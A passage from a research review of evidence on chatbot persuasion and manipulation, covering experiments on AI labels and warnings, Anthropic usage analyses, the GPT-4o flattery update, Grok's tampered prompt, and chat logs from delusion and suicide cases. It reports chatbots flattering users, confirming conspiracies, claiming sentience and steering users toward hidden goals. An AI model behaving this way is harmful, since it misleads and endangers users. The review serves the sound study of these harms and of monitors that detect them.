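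The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have left the most trusting people among the roughly 180 who remained in that group. If the 87 had not changed their minds, the group's average fall would have been about 9 points, too close to 7 to be a clear difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI since the earlier experiment, and that they are especially wary about health. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes its author's own study, which also found that people changed their beliefs more when they thought a human expert was correcting them, but not when they thought ChatGPT was.

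### Whether people see a neutral adviser

Other research suggests people do see AI as neutral. In experiments reported by Stanford (2025), people who read a message arguing against their view on a policy were more open to the opposing side when the message came from an AI. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, says people assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win, but consider AI well informed and more objective.

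The choice of comparison probably explains much of the conflict with Ballot and colleagues' results. An AI may seem neutral compared with a political opponent, but not compared with a trainee social worker who has no obvious side. Answers to a question such as "Do you think chatbots are neutral?" are hard to interpret because respondents choose their own comparison.

Users' opinions about a chatbot's neutrality can also change quickly, and these changes affect how well it persuades them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to correct a misconception. It was less persuasive to respondents who had been randomly chosen to first receive a reason to think it was politically biased. Among those given the stronger version of that reason, ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness were 0.31 SD lower, willingness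 to repeat the exercise was 0.20 SD lower, and trust in AI chatbots in general was 0.10 SD lower.

Many people ask chatbots for advice and may have no position they want to defend. Myra Cheng began researching flattery after Stanford students told her that many of their peers were asking AI for relationship advice, according to *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict* (Daniel, 2026). Students at a technology-minded university may not be typical users.

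Someone who doesn't know whether to end a relationship has less of an opinion to defend than Tomaino's participants did. Arguing back may therefore protect her very little, whether the advice comes from a chatbot or a friend. Her assumptions about the adviser's motives and knowledge may matter more, but experiments on AI labels have mostly tested people who already held an opinion.

### Why people can't report influence they didn't notice

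Asking users whether a chatbot has ever manipulated them is an unreliable way to measure manipulation, because someone who was manipulated without noticing will give the same answer as someone who was never manipulated. Such a survey mostly counts the attempts that people recognised, and recognising an attempt often helps a person resist it. It also counts false alarms, such as when a chatbot disagrees with a user and he becomes sure that liberals programmed it.

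The experiments with hidden goals show that users can fail to recognize a chatbot's influence. Most of the misled shoppers found their agent helpful, and few of the statisticians mentioned their agent when explaining their choices. Knowing that the partner is an AI doesn't seem to solve this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people they were talking to an AI did not make them more aware of an attempt to persuade them, but telling them about the persuasive intent did.

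People can more reliably report other things, such as whether they think a chatbot is neutral, whom they would ask about a problem, and whether they felt pressured. These answers help researchers understand how people approach a chatbot, but they can't establish how it affected them.

### What random assignment can and can't settle

Experimenters can accept that interpretation matters but reply that a treatment doesn't have to be identical for everyone. Psychotherapists say different things to each patient, yet a randomised trial can show whether patients who get therapy recover better than those who don't. Likewise, an experiment on a chatbot measures the average effect of talking to it across all the ways people understand it. Wardle and colleagues agree that such experiments are essential for showing cause and effect, and want other methods to explain how the effects arise.

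Transcripts alone can't show what caused a change of mind. If people who call the chatbot naive change their beliefs less, seeing it as naive may have protected them, or they may have held a strong belief that led them both to insult the chatbot and to resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* coded all 1,927 messages that 238 participants sent to a chatbot and looked for responses that went with smaller changes of belief. It does not conclude that any of these responses caused people to resist manipulation, because participants chose their own responses.

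Experimenters can also randomly assign interpretations of a chatbot, as in the studies of AI labels and political bias, but participants don't always accept what they are told. Among participants whom Boissin and colleagues told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Experimenters also can't randomly assign attitudes that people have built up over years, such as a distrust of technology companies.

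The label may also appear to have no effect because some users trust an AI more than an expert and others trust it less, so their responses cancel out. Researchers could check by asking people before the conversation how they see chatbots, then randomly assigning the label and comparing its effect on the two groups. This would combine the survey questions that Wardle and colleagues propose with the experimenters' random assignment. It would be expensive, because measuring the difference in the label's effect between two equal halves of a sample as precisely as the overall effect takes about four times as many participants.

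## Usage records, incidents and case reports

Outside experiments, people choose for themselves which chatbot to use and what to talk about. To study this ordinary use, researchers have to work from companies' conversation records, faulty updates that became public, hospital notes, court filings and reports on banned accounts. This evidence covers situations that no ethical experiment could create, such as a chatbot agreeing for weeks with a man who thinks spies are following him, but it almost never includes a control group.

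### Conversations that could weaken users' judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment". They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the land is only scrub, press her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

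Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. They also looked for signs that an effect had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| What a conversation could distort | What a severe case looks like | Conversations rated severe | Conversations with signs that it happened |
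|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user hands over moral judgement systematically | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so it is not a share of the severe ones.

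A small AI model first removed conversations that were irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised them. To protect users' privacy, the researchers studied the summaries in groups. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's.

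That is a loose standard for such rare events, because it lets the model rate a moderate case as severe. The 0.076% figure is about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those would be false alarms. The study also misses cases, because the first filter lost roughly one relevant conversation in ten and someone who follows bad advice may never return to mention it. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual effects are probably too low. They may be right, but only if the model rarely reports regret or delusion where there is none.

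The rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software. Software made up around 40% of all use, so the overall average is a poor guide to the rate in conversations about relationships.

When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with them. Users typically raised the belief themselves and built on it each time Claude confirmed it. In one group of conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me").

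These categories cover more than manipulation. A user can let a chatbot make a decision it never pressed to make, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to somebody is not bad in itself. Still, in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, which fits the experiments on flattery. Such conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

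Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Because this figure counts conversations rather than people, a few users in crisis may account for much of it. The calculation also depends on other chatbots and their users being similar to Claude and its users.

### What voters ask

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a similar analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates them to the week of 21 to 27 September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for. EconoTimes describes that figure as the top of the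 margin of error, so the true share may be lower. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, or roughly five conversations.

The totals depend on what counts as politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses different Anthropic data, puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations, 66th out of 189 topics. Anthropic's figure of 5.75% is probably higher because it includes uses such as policy research and help with government services. Free Systems also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

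Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. This matters because persuasion on that day has no time to fade before people vote. Most users wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures. Most users also wanted information in the week of the 2024 election, when, by Anthropic's count, about two-thirds of election conversations were requests for analysis or explanation.

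The earlier evidence on ballot measures suggests that voters are easier to persuade without a party label to guide them. People therefore seem to ask for advice most often where it is most likely to change their vote.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such request, from a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. She asked Claude for strategic voting options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. She had chosen the goal herself, and the advice may have been sound. But if thousands of people asked the same question, they would all get advice based on one model's assessment of the race.

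Usage figures measure how many people a chatbot could influence on a subject, but not how much those people changed their minds. Anthropic also analysed its own product with its own model. In an account of opening some of its data to outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

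### Two faulty updates

Companies occasionally change a chatbot's behaviour for millions of people at once. Two such changes in the spring of 2025 became public because users complained.

On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

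OpenAI warned that the update had gone beyond flattery and could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company published no measurement of how often this happened. The trial had measured whether users liked the model, and the faulty version did well.

The other incident involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. xAI said somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor the bot around the clock.

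xAI published no measurement of whether Grok changed anyone's mind about South Africa. It probably changed few, since the remarks made no sense where they appeared and some of them described the claim as disputed. But users caught the change within hours for the same reason. The subtler prompt in the experiment by Velez and colleagues made users only slightly more suspicious in eight weeks. A prompt written with that much care might have stayed on X for months, so the incidents that become public are probably the clumsy ones.

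### Delusions, self-harm and the limits of a case

Doctors write case reports about single patients when they see something new. In 2025, doctors in Seattle reported on a 60-year-old man who arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic in such amounts. The same year, psychiatrists in San Francisco reported on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot told her "You're not crazy" and encouraged the belief.

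Bromide clearly explains the man's illness, but his doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not tell what it had advised. When they asked an older version about replacing chloride, its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. In the woman's case, the chat logs survive, but the cause of her illness is uncertain. She was taking prescription stimulants and had hardly slept, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She fell ill again three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medicine, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots intensively.

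In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues studied similar logs, with 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Declarations of love and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. These messages may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may have led to more of them.

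Many of the 19 people came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories. Researchers can use their cases to learn what a harmful conversation looks like, but not how many users have one. Researchers also don't know how many people had equally strange conversations and came to no harm, because nobody recruited such people for comparison.

Lawsuits are another source of chat logs, but lawyers choose the extracts to support a case. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company behind Character.AI after his suicide, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into an intense and harmful relationship. In May 2025, a judge let most of her claims go ahead, ruling that the allegations could support a legal claim if true, but not deciding whether they were true. In January 2026, the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her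 and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused the boy's death.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It said in court that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of the logs could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still write something dangerous in between.

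If the logs are genuine, cases like these are good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a person in crisis, which is enough to count as process harm. It is much harder to establish whether the person would have been safe without the chatbot. Psychosis and suicide were common long before chatbots, and people who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because they are awake at night and have stopped talking to their friends.

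In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% (about 1.2 million) showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT. With numbers this large, some people would have a crisis soon after talking to ChatGPT even if it never harmed anyone.

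### Influence operations and scams

The risks discussed so far are to the chatbot's own user. In influence operations and scams, the user is trying to persuade other people, and the chatbot writes the messages.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. One group posed as ordinary Americans and produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories. The other group produced short comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts got little or no response.

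OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, which analysts use to rate how far an operation spreads. This means the activity stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own audience. The scale measures reach, not persuasion, though people have to read a post to be persuaded by it. OpenAI also has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres, and because the fake accounts that posted the cartoons appeared to be connected to a wider network that spread a false story about stolen ChatGPT data.

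Scammers need to persuade only a few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has a chapter on romance scams, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that banned users had posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users, and Anthropic (2025) describes an AI-powered bot for romance scams. The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were using AI to write more believable messages and putting chatbots on fraudulent websites.

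Fraud victims lose money, so the harm is clearer here than anywhere else in the evidence on persuasion. How much AI adds to these losses is unknown. People ran romance scams for decades without AI, and measuring its contribution would require comparing what the same criminals earned with and without it. AI might make each message more convincing, or it might just let one scammer write to many victims in languages he doesn't speak.

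Threat reports also cover only the cases that companies detect and choose to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that much suspicious activity is hard to distinguish from innocent use, since a fraudster and a shopkeeper might both ask for a translation or a website.

### Where are the effects?

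Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, which could limit chatbots' influence even if they out-persuade champion debaters. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This would make campaigning cheaper but not transform it. The AI writes almost for free, so most of the money presumably goes on getting people to read the text.

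Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm elections and found none he considered convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Tadepalli adds that foreign influence operations have been just as weak, and that some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because no one else was replying.

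The text messages are his best evidence. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, as people do in experiments, the average voter on the campaign's list would have moved by 0.17 points. The advertisements are less relevant because the large effects in experiments come from conversations, and an advertisement made with AI is still a fixed message.

His argument from the polls is weaker. Polls miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An effect of a few tenths of a point would be undetectable given a four-point polling error. The result is good evidence that AI did not swing the midterms by several points towards the side that spent more on it, but it can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close race.

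In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers the same conflict and also gives real-world evidence more weight than laboratory results. His best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. He is only moderately confident, partly because researchers may not have drawn out the newest models' full ability. One result that suggests greater ability is an unauthorised experiment on Reddit, in which AI accounts changed many users' minds.

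One reply to the sceptics is that successful persuasion is hard to see. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has ever changed their mind because of a no-name account on X. But someone persuaded by a good fake account would remember it as a real person who made sense, or not remember it at all. *Can AI persuade us?*, by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, reports that people struggle to tell AI-written text from human writing, and that familiarity with AI doesn't consistently help. It suggests that the main danger may come from the volume and coordination of messages, even if each one persuades only modestly. That is possible, but the operations OpenAI caught sent many coordinated messages and still found no audience.

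The sceptics also looked mostly at politics, where outsiders can count votes and read public posts. Tadepalli limits his argument to political and social media persuasion. Nobody outside the companies can see what chatbots tell people about their medicines, savings or marriages, and election results would not show whether those decisions had changed. The lack of visible effects is therefore fairly strong evidence against mass political persuasion by the methods campaigns have tried so far, but very weak evidence about private advice.

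### A rare harm among a billion users

Small effects on many people can also go unnoticed. For example, if a billion people used chatbots for a year and this caused one in 100,000 of them to have a mental breakdown, 10,000 people would be affected. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

A year-long trial with 2,000 users would have a 98% chance of including no such cases. Finding none would rule out only rates above about one in 670.

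National health statistics might not reveal the harm either. Suppose that a million users, or one in 1,000, would have had a breakdown that year without any chatbot, and that chatbots caused another 10,000 breakdowns. An economic downturn or a change in how doctors record diagnoses could easily hide that 1% increase. Chatbots would have caused one in every 101 breakdowns, and the chat logs of the other 100 users might look just as alarming.

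The estimate depends on the assumed rate, and no one has measured the real one. At one in ten million, the estimate falls from 10,000 people to 100, and at one in 10,000 it rises to 100,000.

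## Trials of ways to protect users

Researchers have begun to test ways to protect users from harmful persuasion. Most of these trials resemble the persuasion experiments described earlier, except that some participants also get a label, a warning or a monitoring tool.

### Labels that identify an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes an experiment, run in the week before the rule took effect, that tested labels for this purpose. British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Those who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the campaign's position, and those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. The label gave them little new information, since at least 98% of every group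 said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

Labels also made no clear difference for written messages, whose readers are less likely to know who wrote them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written it. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the estimated difference between an AI label and no label was 0.1 points, plus or minus about 1.8. However, the label described the writer as "an expert AI model", which some readers may have taken as a recommendation.

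The persuasion knowledge model can explain both results, because an AI label identifies the source of a message without revealing its purpose.

Labels have had more effect in some other settings. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on social media posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. If an image looks like a photograph of a real event, learning that an AI made it removes that evidence for the claim, whereas an argument may be just as good whoever wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people's judgements of a message poorly predict whether it changes their minds.

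### Warnings about the chatbot's purpose

In the British experiment, a third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This group's opinions shifted 6.3 points, half as much as those of people who saw no label. They were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and reported more counterarguing, but they were not clearly angrier. That fits the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance, which usually involves anger. The researchers measured awareness and counterarguing after opinions had changed, so the results can't show that either one caused the resistance.

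Showing users a chatbot's instructions protects them only if whoever runs the chatbot discloses those instructions truthfully. A fraudster won't, and even an honest campaign has a reason to be vague, because participants who saw the instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

Giving users a general warning doesn't require the operator's help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a few sentences explaining that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error from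 37% to 60%.

The true reduction may be smaller than half. Orchinik and Rand reached 48% by calculating a percentage for each topic and type of argument and then averaging the percentages. They also averaged the results in points, which showed that the warning reduced the change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved without a warning. The two methods weight the results differently, so it is clearer that the warning helped than by how much.

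Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This extra detail made no clear difference (a reduction of 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning), though it should have helped if knowing the motive is what protects people. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Longer lessons may also work, though it is unclear why. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people played a language model being trained. They became less susceptible to persuasive AI and scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but neither that score nor their trust in AI explained the effect.

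### Alerts during the conversation

Users may forget a warning shown before a chat by the time the chatbot tries to manipulate them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when a second AI model detects a "dark pattern", a way of steering people against their own interests.

The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The researchers had scripted it to flatter participants, favour a brand, claim human experiences, slip in topics participants hadn't raised and give harmful advice. After each of these messages, participants could follow the chatbot's suggestion or reject it. They could also flag any message that seemed manipulative.

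Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns before the chat, an approach based on inoculation theory. One of them also had to write a manipulative message. Two other groups saw warnings during the chat, and one of these had to type a reply to each warning before continuing. Requiring a reply is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept an AI's advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that live warnings with a required reply would protect people best.

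| Protection | Steered suggestions that participants followed | Manipulative messages that they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning with a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning was clearly better than no protection. In one part of the task, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the unprotected participants chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible warnings.

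The prediction about forced reflection failed. But each group had only 30 people, so the difference between the two kinds of live warning could be due to chance, and it is too early to conclude that making people reflect weakens a warning. The briefings may also have helped by an amount that the experiment was too small to confirm.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a larger trial with a bigger effect. The trial had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone seeking financial advice towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive. These participants moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, 78% less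 than the 15.3 points for those without the tool.

This result shows what a nearly perfect detector might achieve. The chatbot recorded its tactic and motive before writing each reply, and the tool displayed that record, so it didn't have to infer either from the text. Two of the researchers who tried to identify tactics from the text alone agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them (between 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement).

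The dog's detector did work from the text alone, and it matched the script on about 80% of messages. Its task was easier, though, because the scripted patterns were fairly crude, such as the chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. A detector that can spot such a claim may still miss a chatbot that leaves out a fact a patient needs.

The tags may also have affected how participants answered, since people who have just read that a chatbot is pushing them towards risky investments may avoid answers that make them look gullible. A follow-up some weeks later would help to show whether the tool had protected participants' beliefs or only changed what they were willing to report.

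### Noticing a tactic and resisting it

Participants who saw the dog's dismissible warnings followed fewer of the chatbot's suggestions than unprotected participants did. However, they flagged about as many messages and were no more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot had used dark patterns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

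Flagging is a weak measure of what people noticed, because it took an extra click and 80% of all participants never did it. Someone who had just watched the dog bark at a message may have seen no reason to flag it too. The ratings afterwards are better evidence, but with groups of 30, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

There is stronger evidence that people can recognise bias without resisting it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes experiments in which people discussed political topics with a chatbot that leaned left or right. About half of those who talked to a biased version correctly called it biased, but it influenced them as much as it influenced the others. In the trial of the dog, people who were better at spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages but were no less likely to follow the chatbot's suggestions.

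According to the persuasion knowledge model, a person may recognise a tactic but not know how to respond to it. Users of the DISARM tool saw manipulative replies tagged on the screen, yet 40% of the messages they wrote showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

People can still both recognize a chatbot's tactics and resist them, as British participants did when they read the chatbot's instructions. A trial should measure both outcomes, because a tool may teach people to name tactics without changing their decisions, or may change their decisions only while they are using it.

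### What a warning does to good advice

A person who ignores everything a chatbot writes is safe from manipulation but gets no help either. Researchers therefore distinguish general scepticism from discernment, the ability to resist bad influence while accepting good influence. The effect of a protection on discernment is roughly:

gain in discernment = fall in the effect of bad advice − fall in the effect of good advice

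If a warning halves the effect of both sound and unsound advice, it has made people more sceptical without helping them tell the two apart. Where most advice is sound, such a warning could do more harm than good.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), shows that a warning can make accurate advice less persuasive. The 2,144 participants were Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that each immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT was instructed not to make anything up and tried to correct the belief. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no warning. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

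These participants wrote more and argued more rather than simply stop listening, much as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. But if the economists are right, they were defending a mistaken view.

The warning was itself one-sided persuasion. Its facts were true, but the researchers chose them to suit the reader's party. Democrats learned that Sam Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. An even-handed notice, which explained that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it, had almost no effect (0.02 SD). DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that a politician could weaken the effect of accurate advice by attacking the chatbot that gives it, while a neutral reminder would do little harm but might not help much either.

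Orchinik and Rand's warning may have a smaller downside. It lowered general trust in AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. But they did not test the warning with accurate advice, and measuring general trust in AI is a poor substitute for that test. The political questions they used usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so people who resisted persuasion had not necessarily judged better.

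The trials of alerting tools have the same gap. The DISARM trial had no honest chatbot for comparison, and the researchers measured only how often people followed the manipulative suggestions. The dog barked about four times per person at messages they had scripted as harmless, so some participants may have grown wary of everything.

Research on helping people spot misinformation mostly uses fixed messages, and its results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell true from false without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

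AI labels may make people worse at telling true information from false. The Debrief, a news site, reports research in which a label made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive.

A direct test of a warning would randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot and show the warning to half of each group. None of these trials of warnings and alerts did this.

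### Protecting the user or changing the model

Developers can also change the chatbot. Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate made its arguments for conspiracy theories less persuasive, but not its arguments against them, so such a change can at least help users tell true claims from false ones. It also protects people who never read warnings. But it depends on the developer, who may want the chatbot to influence users, and it doesn't stop a fraudster who runs a freely available model on his own computer.

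Protections for users can work regardless of what the developer wants, but they require users' attention. People get used to repeated warnings, but researchers tested both alerting tools in only a single session. An independent monitor also has to read every message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that it should run on the user's device, because a company that collected the conversations could learn which people are easiest to steer. They add that a monitor is a second layer of persuasion, so somebody has to check that it does not mislead users.

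No trial has compared the two approaches directly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* treats them as complementary and proposes that when a user objects or refuses, the model should drop its hidden goal or hand the conversation to a model without one. This would help people who notice the manipulation. It would do less for someone who trusts a chatbot more than his family, because he may never object and may see a warning about the chatbot as another attempt to separate him from it.

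## Why evidence of harm is hard to collect

A chatbot might frighten a patient into giving up a medicine she needs, or draw a teenager away from his friends. Researchers are not allowed to cause such harms on purpose to study them, and companies hold most of the records that could reveal them. The people most at risk seldom take part in studies. Regulators and developers also disagree about how much damage manipulation must do to count as harmful.

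### Small stakes by design

Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment is not defensible. Participants in their own work risked only part of a bonus, and a review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation of the experiment and had to take a quiz on it.

Akbulut and colleagues treat these small losses as an indicator of larger ones, and point out that minor harm to each person can add up across a society. But people may guard their savings more carefully than a small bonus, so a tactic that works in the experiment could fail when their savings are at stake. It could also work better outside the experiment, because a patient afraid of dying may be easier to influence than someone choosing between two invented supplements.

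Debriefing also limits what researchers can learn about harm. Hackenburg and colleagues could wait up to ten months before asking people about the same policies again. But researchers who convinced someone that her medicine was dangerous would have to correct that before she left, so they could not learn how long she would have believed it or whether she would have stopped taking the medicine.

Researchers can get round this by randomly assigning protection instead of harm. Researchers who may not assign people to smoke can still assign smokers to a programme that helps them quit. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they paid ChatGPT users to take a break from it. A company could randomly give half of the users who ask about medicines a version of its chatbot that always mentions the best reason against its own advice, then compare how many people in each group stop a prescribed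 drug without seeing a doctor.

A trial that compares the ordinary version of a chatbot with a safer one can only study harm that ordinary use already causes, and it needs many participants to detect rare harms. Suppose the safer version halves the share of users harmed. If the ordinary version harms one user in 100, a trial with about 4,700 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it harms one in 100,000, the trial needs about 4.7 million people in each group for the same chance, and only a large company could run a trial of that size.

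### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to study persuasion outside the laboratory without disclosing the experiment. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

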